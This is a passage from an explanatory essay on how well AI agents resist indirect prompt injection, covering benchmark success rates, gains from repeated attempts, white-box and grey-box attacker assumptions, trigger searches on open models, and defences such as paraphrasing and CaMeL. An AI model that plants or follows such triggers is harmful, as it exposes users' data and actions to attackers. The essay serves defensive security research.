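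Anthropic's models differ widely in robustness. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time on Mythos 5 and 0.93% on Sonnet 5. Robustness also varied in a public competition with 464 participants and about 271,000 attempts. Attackers broke all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The organisers' paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026), reports that robustness depended more on a model's family and training method than on its general ability. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on many others, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Ball and colleagues had seen the same pattern with suffixes on two small models.

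A later benchmark from the same project allows a rough comparison between developers. Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks from it and calculated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, which was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, and its own models without any. But the attacks are a fixed set, chosen because they worked on many models, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

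Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can make repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 in an older benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

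### Resisting every attacker, or raising the cost

Nasr and colleagues apply the strict standard of computer security. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, and they test whether the defence holds rather than how hard it is to break. Cryptography also relies on attacks being hard to compute, but those attacks require more computing power than current technology can provide. By that standard, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors is not secure.

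Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly judge defences by how much harder they make an attack. Google DeepMind argues that formal guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings, so developers of large models can only make attacks harder. Anthropic calls its own tests "deliberately permissive", since real attackers rarely know the exact set-up and may be detected if they try repeatedly. The two standards come from overlapping groups of researchers, as seven people helped write both the Gemini report and *The Attacker Moves Second*.

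Researchers also disagree about how much the attacker should know. Jain and colleagues object to white-box standards because anyone who has a model's parameters can retrain it, but this objection is weaker for prompt injection. An attacker can't retrain another person's agent, but if the agent runs on an open model, they can download a copy of the model and search for triggers with full access. White-box tests are therefore realistic for agents built on open models. For closed models, grey-box tests are a reasonable choice, because attackers can sometimes approximate probabilities that a service doesn't reveal. None of the three attacks on Gemini used gradients, so a white-box attacker might do better than the published figures.

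The cost standard makes sense when each attack costs the attacker something and brings only a limited gain. A jailbreak that takes a week to find and produces one answer may not be worth the effort. But a trigger on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. If 1,000 agents read a page with a $10 trigger that works on 6.2% of them, 62 users lose their data, at a cost to the attacker of about 16 cents each.

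Paraphrasing doesn't clearly meet even the standard of making attacks take more effort. TAP found its best trigger against the unprotected Gemini 2.0 after 4,320 queries, and that trigger always worked. With paraphrasing in place, TAP found a trigger that worked 95% of the time after 1,080 queries. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of a product before targeting a victim, so limits on repeated attempts protect less than they seem to. Only a test with an adaptive attacker can show how much effort an attack takes, so developers need such tests under either standard.

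The strict standard matters most when an agent can do something irreversible, such as sending money. OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. For such agents, Google DeepMind recommends adding defences that don't depend on the model's judgement. One example is CaMeL, a 2025 design that treats the model as untrusted and builds the protection into the system around it.
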